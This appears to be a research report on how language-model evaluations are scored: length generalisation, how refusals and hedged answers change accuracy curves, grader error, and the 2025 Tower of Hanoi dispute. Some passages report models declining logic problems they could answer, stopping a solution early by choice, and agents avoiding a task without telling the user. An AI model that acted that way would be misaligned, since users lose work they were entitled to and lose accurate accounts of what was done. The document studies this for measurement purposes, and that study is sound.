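A measure can hide a failure even when researchers know exactly what the training data contain. *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case. In the original study, McCoy and Griffiths prepared a recurrent network to learn artificial languages from few examples. They reported that it did about as well as a Bayesian learner, a program that favours simple rules that fit the data.

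In one of these languages, every string has some number of *a*'s followed by the same number of *b*'s, as in ab, aabb and aaabbb. Anything that has learned the rule can count the *a*'s and stop after the same number of *b*'s. The score, however, considered only the 25 most frequent strings, and long strings are very rare in this language. The chance that a random string has more than $n$ *a*'s is

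$$\left(\frac{2}{3}\right)^n$$

For $n = 25$, this is about 1 in 25,000. The 25 most frequent strings are therefore those with 1 to 25 *a*'s, and the 1,000 training strings already included lengths up to 16.

The network got a perfect score on this measure. Well and colleagues then tested it on strings with up to 1,000 *a*'s. The longest string it ended correctly had 38 *a*'s. On longer strings, it stopped too early by a growing margin. An accuracy curve that ended at 25 would not have shown this failure.

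With more training strings, the network's score rose, but the longest string it ended correctly got shorter. After training on 10 strings, it scored 0.68, and the longest string it ended correctly had 51 *a*'s. After training on 1,000, it scored 1, but the longest had 38. Going from 16 to 38 is still length generalisation, but a network with a general counting procedure would not fail on every longer string. Networks of this design can count this way, so the design does not explain the failure.

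### Long problems made of familiar parts

The same long problem can be unfamiliar to one system and mostly familiar to another, depending on how much of it each system reads at once. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, compared two ways of using a six-layer transformer to evaluate nested expressions such as

$$\text{add}(\text{square}(\text{double}(2)),\ 1)$$

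The arithmetic keeps only the last digit. Doubling 2 gives 4, squaring that gives 16, which becomes 6, and adding 1 gives 7.

One system wrote all its working in a single text and could read everything it had written so far. The recursive system opened a fresh text for each part of the problem, solved it, and passed back only the answer. Both systems trained on the same problems, with up to 595 tokens of working. The table shows their accuracy on problems that needed more.

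| Length of the working, compared with the training limit | Recursive system | Single text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.25 times | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.5 to 2 times | 99.6% | 14.2% |
| 2.5 to 3 times | 95.7% | 6.2% |
| More than 5 times | 76.4% | 9.7% |

Both systems were almost perfect below the limit, but above it the single-text system soon did little better than guessing, which would be right about one time in ten. For the recursive system, a long problem was mostly a series of short ones like those in its training data. Its accuracy fell at the longest lengths because some of the parts were longer than any it was trained on.

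Yang and colleagues also tested whether the single-text system relied on shortcuts. In one set of training problems, a value from deep in the working always matched the final answer, but in the test problems it no longer did. The single-text system's accuracy fell from 100 to 7 per cent, and it gave the misleading value 92.7 per cent of the time. The recursive system did not have access to that value when it produced the final answer, and it got 87.3 per cent right.

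The experiment shows that changing what a network can read may change how far it generalises, even with the same training problems. Part of the improvement is due to the designers, who decided what information to hide at each step. The experiment used a small network and an artificial task, so it does not show how much recursion would help a commercial model.

### What a fair test needs

A fair test of length generalisation requires known training data, because otherwise the tester can't tell whether a length is new to the model. When the training data is unknown, the best substitute is freshly generated problems. The model can't have memorised their particular answers, but it may have trained on the same kind of problem, so a tester who uses them with a commercial model should claim only to have measured its accuracy at each length.

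The test should also vary one factor at a time. For hundred-digit addition, a tester could make three separate comparisons:

- Put spaces between the digits, which changes the tokens but not the sum.
- Ask for ten ten-digit sums in one reply and require all ten to be right. The model then has to write about as many digits as for one hundred-digit sum, but each sum is short.
- Compare hundred-digit sums that have few carries with others that have many.

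If a model reliably gives ten short sums in one reply but fails on a single long sum, the length of the reply is unlikely to be the cause of the failure.

Finally, the test needs a control that changes the form of a problem but not its difficulty. For addition, the tester can swap the two numbers. The sums 4,786 + 1,358 and 1,358 + 4,786 have the same length, carries and answer, so a system that adds in columns should do equally well on both. If swapping the numbers changes a model's accuracy as much as adding ten digits does, the tester has little reason to attribute its errors on longer sums to their length.

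## How the scoring of refusals changes the accuracy curve

Even with a fair set of problems, the shape of the accuracy curve depends on how the tester scores questions the model declined to answer. The same replies can produce a steep curve or a nearly level one.

### One set of replies, four curves

In an invented example, a model receives 100 sums at each of three lengths. It answers all the 10-digit sums but declines 30 of the 50-digit sums and 70 of the 100-digit sums. The penalised score in the table uses the 3-point penalty that corresponds to a threshold of 0.75.

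| Digits | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy | Selective accuracy | Penalised score | Not-wrong rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95 | 5 | 0 | 95% | 95% | 0.80 | 95% |
| 50 | 60 | 10 | 30 | 60% | 86% | 0.30 | 90% |
| 100 | 20 | 10 | 70 | 20% | 67% | −0.10 | 90% |

Accuracy falls by 75 points and selective accuracy by 28. The penalised score drops below zero, so the model would have scored higher by declining every 100-digit sum. Only the not-wrong rate looks nearly level. It falls by 5 points and then levels off, and with 100 sums per length, a difference that small could easily be chance.

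The not-wrong rate stays up because the number of wrong answers hardly changes:

$$\text{not-wrong rate} = 1 - \text{coverage} \times (1 - \text{selective accuracy})$$

The not-wrong rate, which includes refusals, stays roughly constant because the model declines more sums as its answers become less reliable. At 1,000 digits it could decline 90 of 100 sums, get the other 10 wrong, and still have a not-wrong rate of 90 per cent.

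Zhang and colleagues point out that withholding answers at random lowers the share of wrong answers without improving any of the model's decisions. For example, a model that would get 40 per cent of 100-digit sums right has a not-wrong rate of 90 per cent if it withholds five out of six answers at random.

A tester could compromise by giving each abstention a fraction $v$ of a point, so that the score is $(C + vA)/N$. Between 10 and 100 digits, the invented model's score then falls by $75 - 70v$ percentage points, which is 40 at half credit. The slope of the curve therefore depends heavily on the tester's choice of $v$.

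### If the model had answered everything

Let $H$ be the number of declined questions that the model would have got right if it had answered them. The tester doesn't know $H$, but it must lie between 0 and $A$. If the model's other answers stay the same, its accuracy on the full set would therefore have been somewhere in this range:

$$\frac{C}{N} \;\le\; \frac{C+H}{N} \;\le\; \frac{C+A}{N}$$

The width of the range always equals the share of questions a model declines. For the invented model, the range is 60 to 90 per cent at 50 digits and 20 to 90 per cent at 100 digits. At 10 digits the model declined nothing, so there is no uncertainty.

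If the model had answered every sum, its accuracy would have been at least its ordinary accuracy and at most its not-wrong rate. Anyone who reads a flat not-wrong curve as a flat accuracy curve assumes that the model would have got every declined sum right. Reading selective accuracy as accuracy on all the sums requires assuming that the model would have done as well on the sums it declined as on those it answered.

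*Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (2023) similarly treats abstentions as missing data, and defines the score a system would have had if it had not abstained. In its setup, the system first forms a prediction and then decides whether to give it. But a language model that writes "I don't know" may never have worked out an answer, so there may be none to recover.

### Forcing an answer

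The forced-answer condition narrows the range. Suppose the tester gives the model the 70 sums it declined and tells it to answer them. If it gets 14 right and 50 wrong and still refuses 6, its accuracy at 100 digits is between 34 and 40 per cent.

In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked three models whether the conclusions of logic problems were true or false, first with only those two options and then with "Unknown" as a third. Every problem in the comparison had a true-or-false answer. Adding the third option lowered accuracy by 19.8 percentage points on average, and the models chose it 34.5 per cent of the time.

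The table shows results for one of the two problem sets, whose problems take 1 to 20 steps of deduction. The upper bound is the sum of the two columns before it.

| Model | Correct, with "Unknown" allowed | Declined | Upper bound | Correct, without "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 53.0% | 42.4% | 95.4% | 78.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 23.2% | 69.4% | 92.6% | 61.9% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 54.1% | 38.6% | 92.7% | 76.5% |

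The forced scores all lie well inside the bounds, so neither ordinary accuracy nor the not-wrong rate estimates them well.

Ling and colleagues also retested the models on only the problems the models had declined, this time without the "Unknown" option, and the models got about 66 per cent right. Guessing alone would get 50 per cent right, so if the models could solve some of the problems and guessed on the rest, they could solve about a third. The researchers' conclusion that the models could answer these problems but chose to abstain is therefore too strong for many of them.

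The experiment also shows that giving models an alternative to answering changes what they do. Offering an unrelated word, such as "Cerulean", instead of "Unknown" had almost the same effect. One model wrote that it was using the word as a placeholder for uncertainty. Asking the models why they had declined did not help, because in at least 94.6 per cent of cases they responded that nobody could answer the problem.

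A model that is forced to answer may guess on questions it would otherwise have declined, and it may also treat the other questions differently. The averages from the logic problems suggest a small effect of this second kind. The models got 66 per cent of the declined problems right when the "Unknown" option was removed, which should have raised overall accuracy by about 23 points, but it rose by only 19.8. The shortfall of about 3 points over all the problems means that the models probably did about 5 points worse on the ones they would have answered anyway. The bounds don't allow for this effect, so it is worth publishing results both with and without the "Unknown" option.

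These were lightweight models, and the extra option had little effect on four-option multiple-choice questions. Ling and colleagues found that the effect was stronger on harder problems and could be weaker in larger models. If the effect also grows with difficulty in addition, permission to abstain would lower accuracy most on the longest sums and make the accuracy curve steeper.

### Declining the hard questions

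Selective accuracy can also stay level for a reason unrelated to skill on long sums. A model that can add only when no column carries, and declines every other sum, would answer 4,321 + 1,234 but not 4,786 + 1,358. Its selective accuracy would be 100 per cent at every length, but its coverage would be about 13 per cent on random three-digit sums, 4 per cent on five-digit sums and 0.2 per cent on ten-digit sums. The curve would be level because it measures accuracy only on these easy sums, which become rarer as length increases.

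Real models select less strongly. On the logic problems in the table, selective accuracy with "Unknown" allowed is 92 per cent for DeepSeek, 76 for GPT and 88 for Gemini. These are 12 to 14 points higher than their scores when they had to answer, which suggests that the models tended to decline problems they were more likely to get wrong.

Zhang and colleagues measured this kind of selection in models trained to abstain. One training method, TruthRL, gave a point for a correct answer, took one away for a wrong answer and gave nothing for an abstention. Before this training, the models had wrongly answered an average of 84 per cent of the questions they later declined. The figure ranged from 71 to 92 per cent across nine combinations of model and question set.

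The original models could therefore answer about 16 per cent of the declined questions. With the same share, the invented model would have got about 11 of its 70 declined sums right. Its accuracy at 100 digits would then be about 31 per cent, much nearer the lower bound than the upper. This is only an illustration, since the study used short factual questions and models may decline sums through a different process.

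Comparing models at the same coverage removes part of the problem. Zhang and colleagues use a separate program to rank one model's answers by confidence, then keep as many of the top answers as the other model gave. In a length test, one could compare the most confident 30 per cent of answers at each length. This stops the curve from changing just because the model answers fewer questions, but it still leaves out the other 70 per cent of sums, which matter most to a test of understanding.

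### Replies between an answer and a refusal

A tester can calculate these measures only after deciding which replies are abstentions, and hedged answers make that difficult. Hedged answers include a single answer with a qualification, several answers, a range, and a method without a result. The table shows the grades that replies to 4,786 + 1,358 would receive under two published sets of rules. Bie and colleagues used the first, a number-matching rule, for addition. Zhang and colleagues gave the second to a language model as instructions for grading factual answers. Neither group graded these particular replies.

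| Reply | Number-matching rule | Instructions to a language model |
|---|---|---|
| "Probably 6,144" | correct | not correct, but no clear category |
| "6,144, or possibly 5,144" | correct | incorrect |
| "Between 6,000 and 6,500" | incorrect | no rule for ranges |
| "Add each column from the right and carry where needed" | incorrect | incorrect |
| "It ends in 144, but I'm not sure of the first digit" | incorrect | abstention |

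The number-matching rule removes commas from the reply and marks it correct if any run of digits is identical to the true sum. It therefore accepts a reply that contains the right sum but gives a wrong one as its final answer. Bie and colleagues acknowledge that the test is lenient.

The prompt asked for just the answer, which made the models less likely to list alternatives, so the rule's leniency probably had little effect on their curves. It would matter more in a test that let models write out their working, because a model could write the right total, reject it and still get full marks. The rule is strict about spaces, however, and marks "1 234" incorrect. If a model put spaces in long numbers more often than in short ones, its curve would fall as the numbers got longer, even if it added them correctly.

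Under the language-model instructions, the grade depends heavily on whether the model admits that something is missing. If a model is asked for the names of Barack Obama's children and replies only "Malia", the reply is incorrect. If it adds that it isn't sure about the other child, the reply is an abstention. If the model says it doesn't know the names, the reply is also an abstention if it correctly says that he has two children, but incorrect if it says three. By the same reasoning, a model that stops partway through a sum and says so has abstained if the digits it gives are right, and answered incorrectly if any of them is wrong.

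Other researchers count fewer hedges as abstentions. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025), which tests systems that answer questions about their physical surroundings, counts both "Most likely red" and a reply that lists several possibilities but settles on one as answers.

### Doing nothing without saying so

A system that carries out tasks can also abstain without saying so. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks, such as managing files and booking travel. In each pair, the model should carry out one task and decline a nearly identical one that contains a problem, such as contradictory instructions. It gets credit for the pair only if it handles both correctly.

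In 17.8 per cent of the runs where a model should have declined, it avoided the harmful action but never told the user that anything was wrong. The researchers scored these runs as failures because the silence gave the user nothing to act on. They also recalculated the results giving these runs half credit and then full credit.

| Model | Silence fails | Half credit | Full credit | Share of silent runs |
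|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.4% | 67.0% | 74.7% | 16.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.1% | 61.6% | 64.1% | 6.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.1% | 51.4% | 62.7% | 24.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 33.5% | 45.5% | 57.6% | 37.6% |

Giving refusals full credit raised Kimi K2.5's score by 24.1 points, while three complete runs of the same model under the strict rule differed by only 3.3 points. Claude Opus 4.7, which was nearly tied for first under the strict rule, fell to fifth with full credit. The correlation between the strict and full-credit rankings was 0.809, where 1 would mean no change in order. Half credit changed the ranking much less, with a correlation of 0.958.

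Testing in pairs prevents a model from scoring well just by declining. A model that always declines fails the first task in every pair, and one that never declines fails the second. A model that ignores the task and declines at random with probability $q$ handles both correctly with probability $q(1-q)$, which is at most 25 per cent.

A tester could apply the idea to addition by pairing each problem with a copy that has one digit missing. The model would have to solve the complete problem and decline the incomplete one. If it declined complete problems more often as the numbers grew, its score would fall, however well it recognised the incomplete ones.

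### Replies that testers leave out

Zhang and colleagues calculated their results only on questions for which every method they compared gave a valid output. If one method broke the required format or repeated itself endlessly, they dropped the question for all the methods.

They give two reasons for this. First, their analysis ranks answers by confidence, and an invalid answer has no confidence score. Second, invalid answers came mostly from models that had not yet had the proposed training, so counting them as errors could have made the proposed method look better than it was. Both reasons are sound when comparing methods on the same kind of question.

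The same rule would suit a length test much less well, because long problems may cause more of the invalid replies. Suppose 40 of the invented model's 70 declined replies at 100 digits were actually unfinished or badly formatted. Dropping them would leave 20 correct answers out of 60 and raise accuracy from 20 to 33 per cent. Dropping all 70 would raise it to 67 per cent, which is the selective accuracy. If a second model gave invalid replies to different sums, the rule would drop those too, and the remaining problems would probably be easier than the original set.

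Liu and colleagues excluded 83 runs, about 1 per cent of the total, 77 of which had reached the 30-turn limit without finishing. When they counted the excluded runs as failures, the ranking hardly changed, although Claude Opus 4.7 moved ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Exclusions can affect results much more when most of them involve the largest problems, as in the 2025 argument over truncated Tower of Hanoi solutions.

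### How often graders misread an abstention

A program can easily check a sum, but deciding whether a reply declines to answer often takes judgement. Most of the large studies use a language model to identify refusals, and a few have compared its labels with people's.

*AgentAbstain* used GPT-5.4 as the grader. It disagreed with the majority of three human judges on 4 of 200 replies, and each time it labelled the reply an abstention when the majority did not. Those errors made up about 3 per cent of the replies that were not abstentions. In a second check, with new judges and new tasks, it was wrong on 2 of 80 replies, once in each direction. Over both checks, GPT-5.4 agreed with the human majority 97.1 per cent of the time, compared with 87.7 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5. All three human judges gave the same label to only 91.5 per cent of the first 200 replies.

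Zhang and colleagues checked their grader, gpt-oss-20b, on 300 short factual answers. It agreed with the human labels 91 per cent of the time, and only one of its mistakes confused a wrong answer with an abstention. Nearly all the others were correct answers that it didn't mark as correct. However, 200 of the 300 answers came from models whose instructions didn't mention declining to answer, so the sample may have contained few abstentions that were hard to grade.

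These error rates may not apply to other graders. Inspect Evals' *AbstentionBench*, a public version of the 20-dataset test described earlier, uses Llama 3.1 8B as its grader by default, a much smaller and older model than GPT-5.4. Its documentation reports a recall of 0.657 and a precision of 0.542. These figures measure how well the tested model, also Llama 3.1 8B, declined the right questions, as judged by the grader. They don't measure the grader's own error rates.

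If a grader mistakes some wrong answers for abstentions, the not-wrong rate rises but ordinary accuracy doesn't change, because accuracy scores both as zero. Suppose the grader misreads 3 per cent of wrong answers this way, and a model gets 80 out of 100 long sums wrong. The not-wrong rate on those sums rises by 2.4 percentage points. It rises less on short sums, where there are fewer wrong answers, so the error makes the not-wrong curve slightly flatter.

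## The Tower of Hanoi dispute of 2025

In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported that models' accuracy fell to almost zero on simple puzzles. A widely shared reply objected that their grader had counted unfinished answers and answers to unsolvable puzzles as failures. The two sides disagreed about what a drop in accuracy shows and how to score a model that stops before the end.

### The puzzle and Apple's experiment

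The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of discs on the first peg, with the largest at the bottom. The solver has to move the stack to the third peg, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. One procedure works for any number of discs. To move $N$ discs, move the top $N-1$ to the spare peg, move the largest disc to the third peg, and then move the other $N-1$ on top of it. If $M_N$ is the number of moves, this gives

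$$M_N = 2M_{N-1} + 1 = 2^N - 1$$

Three discs take 7 moves, five take 31, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues used the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers on a line have to swap sides. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there. The fourth puzzle was a version of Blocksworld.

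"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 with its non-reasoning counterpart, V3. These models could write up to 64,000 tokens. Some tests also included OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model gave 25 replies at each puzzle size, and a simulator checked every move. The solution didn't have to be the shortest, but one illegal move made the whole reply wrong.

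On the smallest puzzles, the models without extended reasoning matched or beat the reasoning models. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and the accuracy of both kinds fell to near zero on large ones. On the Tower of Hanoi, Claude with reasoning was nearly perfect with five discs, but its accuracy had collapsed by eight.

Two other findings suggested a problem beyond low scores. The models wrote more reasoning as the puzzles grew, but began to write less near the size where their accuracy collapsed, even though most were far below their token limit. This decline was strongest in o3-mini. The models also failed at about the same size when the researchers put a solution procedure in the prompt. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise.

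The result with the supplied procedure is more convincing for the Tower of Hanoi than for Checker Jumping, the only other puzzle tested this way. The Hanoi procedure generates the correct moves directly. The Checker Jumping procedure is a trial-and-error search that backs out of dead ends, so a model following it still had to do most of the solving itself.

The researchers also removed replies that didn't follow the requested format, but didn't report how many. R1's score of 18.2 per cent at eight discs is impossible with 25 replies but would fit 4 correct out of 22, and its 44.1 per cent on a four-block puzzle would fit 15 out of 34. The number of graded replies therefore seems to have varied. If a model gave up without listing any moves, its reply may have been removed, whereas if it listed forty correct moves and then stopped, its reply was probably kept and marked wrong.

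### Lawsen's objections

Alex Lawsen, who worked at the funding organisation Open Philanthropy, replied with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). He credits the language model Claude Opus with most of the writing and says he left it off the author list only because the preprint server's rules forbid listing it.

His first objection was that models sometimes stop on purpose. He quoted a reply that a Twitter user got when repeating the Hanoi test: "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here." A grader that checks only for a complete list of moves can't distinguish this from an inability to continue. In this report's terms, the reply is an abstention, and Apple's scoring counted abstentions either as wrong or not at all.

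Lawsen also pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds only three people. Apple had tested such cases and scored every reply as a failure. He said models lost marks for correctly recognising that these puzzles were unsolvable, but he gave no example of a model doing so. As with the impossible Blocksworld goals, the correct answer was that no solution exists, and the grader had no way to give credit for it.

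Next, he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 for a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs, rather than for the solution itself. He reports "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, but gives no figures and says he could not afford enough trials for a strong statistical test.

This shows less than it seems to, because the usual program for the Tower of Hanoi takes the number of discs as an input, so a model that can write it for three discs has also written it for fifteen. Almost any model that knows the program would therefore be equally accurate for any number of discs. The program is also a textbook example that the models had probably seen many times. As with Gemini's addition programs, a computer then does the part of the task on which the models had failed.

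A smaller complaint was that the Blocksworld prompt, as Lawsen quotes it, asked for the minimum sequence of moves, although the grader accepted any valid sequence. A minimum sequence is far harder to find. The prompt in Apple's revised paper doesn't contain the word "minimum".

The comment's argument about length changed between versions. An earlier version assumed that a model had to write out the complete list of moves again at every step, which would have used up the token limit at around seven discs and explained the collapse. Readers pointed out that models don't do this. The corrected estimate is about 10 tokens per move, so a 12-disc solution of 4,095 moves takes roughly 41,000 tokens and fits within the 64,000-token limit. Lawsen concedes that the models collapsed well before that point, but argues that they must have chosen to stop early, perhaps because they misjudged how many tokens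 they had left.

In a post quoted by Kellogg (2025) in *Bluesky Thread*, he later wrote that he had meant the reply as "obvious satire". According to The Decoder, he described it as a joke full of errors, not a genuine rebuttal. By then many people had taken it seriously, and RCR Wireless' *Anthropic fires back* had to correct its claim that Anthropic was the lead author. The reply's objection about River Crossing is correct whatever its author intended, so Marcus goes too far in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper* when he uses the joke as a reason to dismiss the whole reply.

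### Apple's answer

In the revised version of *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee and colleagues answer the critics' objection about length by pointing to where the models made their first mistake. With eight discs, this was at about move 40 of 255 (50 in another passage), and with ten discs it was usually within the first 100 of 1,023 moves. A model that fails this early hasn't run out of room for its answer. They also removed all puzzles with more than 12 discs, the largest size that fits under the corrected estimate.

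This rules out the token limit as an explanation. *BeyondBench* (2025), by Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, allows a slightly higher 12 tokens per move. At that rate, the full eight-disc solution takes only 3,060 tokens, not counting any reasoning beforehand.

The record of first failures doesn't fully answer the objection that models stopped on purpose. The simulator recorded the move at which each wrong solution first failed, but the paper doesn't explain what it recorded for a list that was correct but incomplete. If a model wrote 40 correct moves and then said that the pattern continued, the reply might appear in the data as a failure at move 40. The researchers could settle this by counting the replies that stopped without an illegal move and asking the models to continue them.

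In their revision, Shojaee and colleagues drop the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They explain that these puzzles need a boat that holds four, which makes them "less suitable" for testing planning, but they never say plainly that the original versions had no solution. The remaining puzzles, with two to five pairs, can all be solved. They argue that little has changed, because most of their models already failed at three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings. This argument is fair for the models they tested.

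They also reject the request for a program. They say a teacher who sets an integral to be done by hand already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student understands the method. The comparison is a fair objection to a model that relies on a memorised program. But a student who knew the method and made one slip in 255 lines would usually get most of the marks, whereas Apple's grader gave none.

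### Do slips explain the collapse?

Suppose a model solves 97 per cent of five-disc puzzles. If its slips are independent, its chance of getting through 255 moves is

$$0.97^{255/31} \approx 0.78$$

The table extends this calculation to other sizes. It also reverses the calculation, starting from R1's score at eight discs, the only exact Hanoi score in the text of Apple's paper.

| Discs | Moves | Predicted from 97% at five discs | Predicted from 18.2% at eight discs |
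|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 81% |
| 6 | 63 | 94% | 66% |
| 7 | 127 | 88% | 43% |
| 8 | 255 | 78% | 18% |
| 9 | 511 | 61% | 3% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 37% | 0.1% |

Accuracy falls sharply partly because it is plotted against the number of discs. Each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the accuracy if every move has the same independent chance of error. R1 collapsed at nine discs, as a constant error rate of about 0.7 per cent per move would predict. Shojaee and colleagues also report that R1, Claude and o3-mini each solved more than half of the puzzles that took roughly 100 moves, which is close to the 43 per cent in the table for 127 moves. R1's results are broadly compatible with independent errors, although its accuracy at five discs would have to be well below 100 per cent.

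Claude's results are not consistent with a constant error rate per move. Even if it solved all 25 five-disc puzzles, its true accuracy there could have been as low as 89 per cent, which would predict 37 per cent at eight discs. But a model with 37 per cent accuracy would fail 25 times in a row only about once in 100,000 tries. The position of the first mistake is also evidence against a constant rate. A model that typically goes wrong at around move 40 makes an error on about 2.5 per cent of moves, and at that rate it would solve fewer than half of all five-disc puzzles. Claude solved nearly all of them, so its moves must have become less reliable on larger puzzles.

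However, the opening moves didn't become harder. The shortest solution for 12 discs starts by moving the top 10 discs to the third peg, so its first 1,023 moves are the same as the solution for 10 discs. A model running the standard procedure should do no worse on those moves with 12 discs. Yet Claude got through more than 100 moves with 10 discs and failed before move 50 with 12. Chance could easily produce that difference between two single attempts, but not so easily between averages over 25 attempts.

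A language model normally chooses each token partly at random, which can lead to slips. To test whether this explained the collapse, Shojaee and colleagues switched the randomness off for R1. It did slightly worse, collapsing at eight discs instead of nine. Random choice is therefore not the main cause, but a model can miscalculate without it, so slips remain a possible explanation.

Errors that build on one another could explain a steeper fall. *A model of errors in transformers* assumes that small inaccuracies in attention accumulate over a text, and that the model goes wrong when their total crosses a threshold. Its formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate $r$ and the number $q$ of independent directions in which the model can plausibly go wrong. When $q = 2$, the formula for a task of $c$ steps simplifies to

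$$1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}$$

With this formula, a success rate of 97 per cent at 31 moves falls to 5 per cent at 255 moves, instead of 78 per cent. With $q = 1$, it falls to 21 per cent. So a model can go from near-perfect to near zero when three discs are added, without any sudden loss of ability.

The paper tested this idea on the Tower of Hanoi. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and R1 had to write out the first $c$ moves for ten discs, usually with 200 attempts at each value of $c$. The discs had random labels so that the models could not recite a memorised solution. The prompt gave a rule for choosing the disc to move, based on the position of the rightmost 1 in the move number written in binary. Move 12 is 1100, for example, and its rightmost 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disc moves.

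Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew, following the predicted curve. The paper attributes this to an accumulation of small errors rather than a failure of reasoning, though it notes that the formula, which assumes independent errors, fits its data poorly.

This is good evidence that a cliff can occur even when the model has the procedure, but weaker evidence for the proposed mechanism. A formula with two adjustable numbers can fit curves of many shapes, and a version that assumed less correlation between the errors fitted about as well. A model that switched to a worse method on longer tasks might produce a similar curve. The paper suggests that Gemini Pro may have changed methods as problems got longer in ordinary addition, where the formula failed completely.

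### Solving the puzzle a few moves at a time

If long answers were the main obstacle, shorter ones should help. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each new request from the position it had reached. They ran ten trials for each size from three to ten discs. The model still failed consistently from about eight discs upwards. Ten failures out of ten would be consistent with a true success rate of up to 26 per cent, but not with a rate of 78 per cent.

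The new format also made the task harder in one way, because a model that receives only a position must work out where it is in the solution, while a model writing a single long solution can continue the pattern it has begun. When two copies of Gemini took turns, they began to struggle at only four discs. In most trials they made only legal moves but kept returning to earlier positions. They also kept writing at length, so giving up can't explain their failure.

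The results for River Crossing were very different. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles. A puzzle is solvable if the boat holds at least four people, or if it holds $k$ people and there are at most $2k-1$ pairs. Gemini reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four. The solution is long but repetitive. Two pairs cross and one pair comes back, so nobody is ever without their own agent. Repeating this takes 197 crossings, not many fewer than the 255 moves for eight discs in the Tower of Hanoi.

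Gemini had the most trouble with five pairs and a three-person boat, where there are few ways to avoid breaking the rule. The paper suggests that more than five pairs would be easier in the same boat, but those puzzles have no solution under the paper's own condition. Gemini had little trouble with two-person boats, including the three-pair puzzle that most of Apple's models failed. Apple's remaining River Crossing result therefore applies to certain models, not to reasoning models in general. The number of moves is also a poor measure of difficulty, which Lawsen had argued and which Apple's own comparison between puzzles supports.

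### Playing with a board that keeps track

Researchers can also test the slip hypothesis by keeping track of the discs for the model. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), Su, Marques and colleagues first repeated Apple's test with up to eight discs and a limit of 30,000 tokens. Accuracy still collapsed even though no reply reached the limit, so the limit didn't cause the collapse, though a model could still have stopped before finishing the solution.

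They then connected Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1, both without extended reasoning, to a simulated board. Each model made one move at a time and was then given the new position and all its earlier moves. The board blocked illegal moves, so trying one no longer made the whole attempt fail. The model could end the game at any time.

Both models did worse than when they wrote the whole solution at once. They returned to positions they had already visited and often repeated the same moves from there. At eight discs, they reused an earlier continuation about 40 per cent of the time.

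Slips don't explain this well, since a player who knew the procedure could recover from a wrong move on a board that shows every position. Su and colleagues conclude that the models follow likely patterns instead of reasoning. Another possibility is that the models know a procedure that works from the starting position but don't know how to continue from an arbitrary one. Many people who can solve the puzzle from the start would have the same difficulty. The study ran each condition only once, so its exact percentages are unreliable.

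### A million moves in small calls

In November 2025, Meyerson and colleagues reported a solution of more than a million moves, made up of many small calls to a language model. The smallest Hanoi puzzle that needs that many moves has 20 discs and takes 1,048,575. To have an even chance of finishing it without a mistake, a system must average no more than about one error in 1.5 million moves. Such a result shows that a system built around a language model can be extremely reliable over many steps, but it doesn't show that the model can solve the puzzle in one reply.

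The difference matters because the designers may supply much of the procedure. *LEAD* (2026), which studies the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, gives the model the best strategy in the prompt. In one condition, each call receives only the current position and returns one move and the next position. Success in this condition shows that the model can carry out single steps. The program that makes the calls stores the position and controls when the next move is requested, which is part of the work that Apple wanted the model to do.

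The models in Apple's study are now old, and results for newer ones come mostly from other tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro did well in the planning study described earlier, even with random names. But accuracy can still fall steeply without tools. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) found that leading models got about 1 per cent of its deepest circuit problems right without tools, and 44 out of 50 right when they could run code.

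A perfect Hanoi score from a newer model would also be hard to interpret. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), which also uses the puzzle at increasing sizes, warns that high scores may reflect better reasoning, more exposure to similar problems in training, or a higher limit on reasoning length. Exposure is especially likely for this puzzle after the publicity of 2025.

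### Which claims survived

As Apple's main measurement showed, reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably write out the solution for eight or more discs. Other groups found much the same with Gemini 2.5 Pro and with a lower token limit that no reply reached. The finding that giving models a procedure doesn't prevent the collapse also held up when tested with a different rule and far more attempts.

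The conclusion that the models lack generalisable problem-solving abilities is much less secure. Accumulating errors can produce the same sudden drop in accuracy. They would also explain why supplying the procedure doesn't help, since a model may already have the right procedure and fail to carry it out. The best evidence for Apple's conclusion now comes from the simulated board, where models kept returning to the same positions although they were shown every position, but that evidence is from two models without extended reasoning.

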